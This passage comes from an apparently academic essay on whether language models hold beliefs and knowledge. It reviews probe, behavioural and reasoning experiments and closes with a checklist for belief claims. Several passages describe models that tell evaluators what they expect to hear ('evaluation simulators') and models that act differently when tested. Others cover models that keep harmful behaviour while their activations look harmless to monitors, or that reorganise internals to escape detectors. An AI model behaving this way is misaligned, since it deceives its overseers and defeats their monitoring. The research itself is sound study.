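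This is good evidence that capable models act as if they had degrees of belief, at least in one-off decisions of this kind. It also supports tests of lying such as the MASK benchmark, which work only if a model has beliefs to compare with its statements.

The consistency of the outputs is much weaker evidence about mechanisms. A common cause of the 16 outputs could be the profile that all the prompts about one patient share, rather than a state inside the model. One mechanism might produce the probabilities and another the decisions, and they would tend to agree if both responded to the patient's age and blood pressure. The prompts also told the model to write out its reasoning before answering. A capable model might write down an estimate, compare it with the threshold and then choose, in which case much of the consistency would come from the written reasoning.

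In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, so part of what $z$ measures belongs to one conversation and not to the model's parameters. Smolin and Wilder don't claim to have found how models realise their beliefs, and they warn against assuming that models do this as humans do. Their method gives interpretability researchers a precise pattern of behaviour to explain.

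### Belief and acceptance

A lawyer preparing a defence may take it as given that her client is innocent without believing it. Michael Bratman called this attitude acceptance. To accept a proposition is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes can't distinguish acceptance from belief. Their argument is roughly this:

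1. A state of acceptance can affect what a model writes, occur across many subjects and be fairly coherent, so it can pass the usual tests for a belief-like representation.
2. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to another, while acceptances change with what is at stake.
3. A probe that predicts whether statements are true does not measure how a state changes with evidence and stakes.
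4. So a probe of this kind cannot show that a model believes something and does not merely accept it.

The third premise is true of most experiments with truth probes, which use plain factual statements with nothing at stake. But a researcher can use the same probe in many contexts. If its reading for "the client is innocent" is high while the model drafts the defence and low when someone asks for the model's own opinion, that is evidence of acceptance. So the argument is a good reason to vary the context, but a much weaker reason to prefer behaviour to activations as evidence.

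Behaviour that changes with the stakes can be misleading too. Suppose a software agent deletes a file it takes to be a spare copy, but asks for permission first when the file contains a company's accounts. It may have only accepted, rather than believed, that the file was a copy. Or it may have been 95 per cent confident both times, and judged a 5 per cent risk too high for the accounts. Smolin and Wilder's method could help because it separates the degree of belief from the threshold for acting. If $z$ stays the same when the costs change and only the decision changes, that looks like belief. If $z$ falls because more is at stake, that looks more like acceptance. However, the costs in their experiment were only numbers in a prompt, and a model might react differently when its actions have real consequences.

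#### Changing the evidence and the instructions

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, combined an internal measure with behaviour. They gave models a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York, and then asked the corresponding question. While a model reasoned about its answer, they copied its activations into a separate prompt that asked for a description, and checked whether the description mentioned Paris or New York. They scored each answer by the proportion of layers and steps at which the description mentioned it.

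For Gemma-3 27B, the true answer led by a median of 0.45 when there was no false claim. The false answer led by 0.22 when the claim came from an anonymous Reddit post and by 0.40 when it came from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. A belief should respond to better evidence in this way, although a capable model should not be so easily persuaded about well-known facts. Amplifying the representation of a chosen answer also steered the final answer towards it in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model and task.

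But instructions also changed the score. The false answer led by only 0.01 when the prompt told Gemma to trust its own knowledge, and by 0.49 when the prompt told it to treat the user as authoritative. An instruction to defer to the user gives Gemma little evidence about France, so this looks more like acceptance than belief. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as whatever guides the model's response, and say that the model need not hold it true. Their experiment therefore shows that these representations influence answers, but not that they are beliefs in the ordinary sense.

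#### Putting a model under pressure

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, used only conversation to test how stable models' commitments are. They chose five propositions that people rarely give up, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth isn't flat, and pressed sixteen models to abandon them without offering specific counterevidence. In one conversation, the researchers got a model to agree that they were friends and that friends trust each other, and it then accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Newer models often resisted for longer, but the researchers still found conversations in which models reversed or suspended these commitments.

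Beliefs that disappeared this easily would not be very stable. But a person might agree that Barcelona is the capital of Spain to end a tiresome conversation, and still book a ticket to Madrid to visit the Spanish parliament. Sokol and colleagues accept that their results don't settle what happens to a model's internal representations. They also looked for at least one conversation in which the pressure worked, and did not measure how often it works, so we can't infer much about normal use from their results. The obvious next experiment is to use a truth probe throughout the conversation, and then ask the model for practical help that depends on the answer.

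#### Severe tests

Friedman and Duede recommend varying a model's instructions, prompts, tools and earlier conversation. They want the tests to be *severe*, meaning that a model would almost certainly fail them if the hypothesis were false. In the calculation, a severe test has few false alarms.

Suppose again, for illustration, that a model with the belief about Canberra passes a set of severe tests 60 per cent of the time, and a model without it passes 5 per cent of the time. If the detector has found nothing and its mechanism accounts for half of cases, passing the tests raises the probability that the model has the belief from 0.57 to about 0.94. If the mechanism is the only realiser, the probability rises from 0.20 to about 0.75. Both figures assume that the tests and the detector are independent once we know whether the model has the belief. They wouldn't be independent if the researcher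 had chosen the detector because it agreed with the same tests.

### Answers that match what the evaluator thinks

Behavioural evidence also has limits. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models' descriptions of their own workings are often misleading, and that a model may act differently when it detects a test. Friedl and colleagues' theorem concerns a more basic problem, which can arise even if a model does not intend to deceive anyone.

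One example is an AI weather reporter that reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. During training, the developers can check its answers about anything that was measured. They can't directly check its answers about sunshine, which nobody measured, but a capable system could often infer from the other measurements whether the sun was shining.

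Suppose the developers reward answers about sunshine that agree with their own best guess, and that this guess is right on every day used in training. A system that reports its own best guess then gets full marks, but so does one that predicts what the developers will guess. A later day is warm and dry with thick cloud. The developers would guess that it was sunny, but both systems can tell from a subtle pattern in the temperatures that it was not. The first system answers "cloudy" and the second answers "sunny". Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of system an evaluation simulator.

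Their impossibility theorem generalises this. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. A training strategy that does not distinguish between systems that perform optimally in training may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. A related theorem covers evaluators who do make mistakes in training. If a system can learn the pattern of those mistakes, every fully capable system will be a simulator, because the feedback also rewards predicting the mistakes.

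The theorem defines an honest answer as the one the system considers most likely. It also assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that the system is never wrong about what it observes, and that every question is about the value of one variable. These assumptions mostly make honesty easier to achieve, since real developers also have to translate between their own concepts and the system's. The assumption of indifference is more open to doubt. Real training might favour honest systems, perhaps because honesty is simpler to learn, but it might equally favour simulators. The theorem shows only that a simulator *may* result, without giving a probability. It also does not rule out training methods that use internal evidence, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for further work.

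Although the theorem is about training, the same ambiguity affects tests of belief. A simulator might pass Smolin and Wilder's test perfectly, but if it made every estimate and bet as the evaluator would, $z$ would measure the evaluator's degree of belief, not the system's. One remedy is to test cases where the researcher knows the truth but the system has reason to think the evaluator doesn't. For the weather reporter, a researcher could use sunshine-recorder readings that the developers never saw. This works only if somebody can find out the truth, so it doesn't help with the questions for which people would most need an honest system.

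### Facts that models hold but do not express

A model can also fail to give an answer even though it has the information to do so. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues measured a model's knowledge of each question by pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one and counting how often the correct answer scored higher. They computed one set of scores from the model's output probabilities and another from a probe on its activations.

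One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma-2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of them, and the probe did so in all eight. The probe gave its highest score to "Volvo Buses", which the model never produced in 1,000 attempts.

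Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's score was on average 40 per cent higher than the best score based on outputs. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. For 9 per cent of questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the correct answer first once the researchers had added it to the list.

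This shows that the models contain information they don't express in these conditions, but not that they believe the answers. The probe may use information that the rest of the model doesn't use, and recognising a correct answer on a list is easier than recalling it. Models were also better at judging whether a given answer was true than at producing it themselves, so some of what was missing from one kind of behaviour was present in another.

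#### Finding the right prompt

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) suggest that the right prompt might elicit some of this hidden knowledge. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original text that precedes the fact, then either asked it to continue the text or asked it a question about the fact. To see whether the model knew the fact, they asked four questions without the text, two in each direction. For example, one might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and another which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

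The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent. A model counts as knowing a fact only if it answers all four questions correctly more than half the time, so these failures include facts that it could recall in only one direction. On multiple-choice questions, the reversed versions were no harder than the direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models often have the information but cannot always recall it.

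Reasoning helped models recall 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had stored but failed to recall without it. A wrong answer to one short question may therefore mean that the model lacks the fact, or only that the question didn't help the model recall it.

#### What reasoning adds

Reasoning helps models answer simple questions, which is surprising because there is little to work out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured how often at least one was right. Reasoning raised this rate for every model, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Questions that needed several steps didn't benefit noticeably more than simple ones.

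They found two explanations. One is that writing more text gives the model more computation before it answers. When they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, its accuracy was 26.2 per cent on one set of questions, compared with 20.6 per cent without reasoning, and 55.4 per cent on another, compared with 45.7 per cent. More repetition helped only up to a point, and on the first set accuracy fell again when the filler was very long.

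The other explanation is that recalling related facts helps the model retrieve the answer. Gekhman and colleagues extracted a short list of facts from the reasoning, removed statements that gave the answer away, and showed the list to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. However, invented facts in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely.

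Both explanations are compatible with a stored answer that is hard to reach. But the second is also compatible with a model that works out the answer from other facts, as the inferring system does. Removing explicit statements of the answer doesn't rule out inference, because the remaining facts might still imply the answer. To tell whether the answer is stored or inferred, a researcher could change one of the listed facts and see whether the answer changes as it would if the model were inferring it.

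The difference between storing a fact and working it out matters most to a representationalist, because when a search fails to find a stored fact, the model might not store it, even though it can reliably work out the answer.

### Multiple realisability as an objection to mechanistic safety methods

Some researchers think that multiple realisability seriously limits what interpretability can contribute to AI safety. *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, a series of posts on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, develops a position paper that the research group Groundless attributes to Matt Farr and colleagues. They claim that mechanistic work relies on the assumptions that the structure of AI systems will stay much the same as they become more capable, and that this structure will remain a good guide to what the systems do.

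The case against the second bet relies partly on the finding that networks can compensate for an ablated layer, and on evidence that, under deliberate pressure, models can keep a harmful behaviour while their activations look harmless to monitors. Farr and colleagues conclude from results like these that one behaviour can have many realisers, so researchers can't safely infer behaviour from the structures they know about.

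Farr and colleagues argue against the first bet by describing several ways a method might stop working. Somebody might give an existing model new tools that reveal untested abilities. Humans or AI systems might invent a new architecture, or a system might modify itself. Farr and colleagues also fear that advanced systems could reorganise their internal representations in ways that escape scrutiny, and that groups of AI systems could cause harm together even if each one looked safe alone.

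Multiple realisability is a strong objection to the argument that a new model has no dangerous plans because a detector developed on older models has found none. The mechanism the detector targets might account for 90 per cent of dangerous planning in the old models but 10 per cent in the new one, and the detector's results would not reveal the change. If a model is also under pressure to avoid detection, the possibility of another mechanism matters even if ordinary training rarely produces one.

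Multiple realisability is much less convincing as an argument against mechanistic methods in general. A positive finding can be valuable even if no other model has the same mechanism. If researchers find a dangerous plan in one model and show that it affects the model's actions, they don't need a theory that covers every possible AI system. The evidence of compensation is also limited, because only part of the effect looked like the model retrieving the answer in a second way.

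There may also be fewer possible realisers than the argument suggests. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* argues that a mental state's function limits which physical states can realise it, so widespread multiple realisation is less likely than Putnam supposed. The paper is about brains, but a similar point applies to AI systems. Finding another mechanism that produces one harmful answer is probably fairly easy, but it should be harder to find one that also supports the right inferences, advice and plans in hundreds of situations. A monitor that looks for states with many of a belief's effects might therefore be harder to evade, though researchers would need to test this.

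Behavioural findings, like internal ones, may not carry over to a new setting. A model that behaves well as a chatbot may behave quite differently with access to a company's email, even if its parameters stay the same. A change in architecture or tools is therefore a reason to repeat both the internal and the behavioural tests.

### A checklist for claims about belief and knowledge

A researcher who wants to claim that a system believes or knows a proposition, $p$, could work through these steps in order.

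1. Say which system the claim is about. It could be a model's parameters, the model in one conversation, or an agent that also has a memory and tools.
2. State which theory of belief the claim relies on. If the claim is about knowledge, also say what knowledge requires beyond true belief.
3. Ask about $p$ in different words, formats and directions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Don't treat one wrong answer as proof that the system lacks the information.
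4. Check whether the system uses $p$ in inferences, advice and decisions. Predict the results in advance, and include tests that it would probably fail if it didn't believe $p$.
5. Change the evidence and the stakes separately. A belief should respond to the evidence, while a change in the stakes should affect only how sure the system needs to be before it acts.
6. Look for an internal state that carries the information, then change it and check several kinds of behaviour. Include negations, stories and characters with false beliefs.
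7. Test rival explanations, such as an association between words, acceptance without belief, or a prediction of what the evaluator wants to hear.
8. If the search finds nothing, say which mechanism it could have found and how often it finds it in clear cases. Look for other mechanisms before concluding that the system lacks the belief.
9. Estimate the rates of misses and false alarms on examples not used to build the detector, then combine the internal and behavioural evidence without counting anything twice.
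10. For a claim of knowledge, check that $p$ is true. If the chosen account requires more, investigate where the belief came from and whether that source is reliable.
11. Repeat the important tests after further training or a change in the system's tools, and whenever $p$ itself may have stopped being true.
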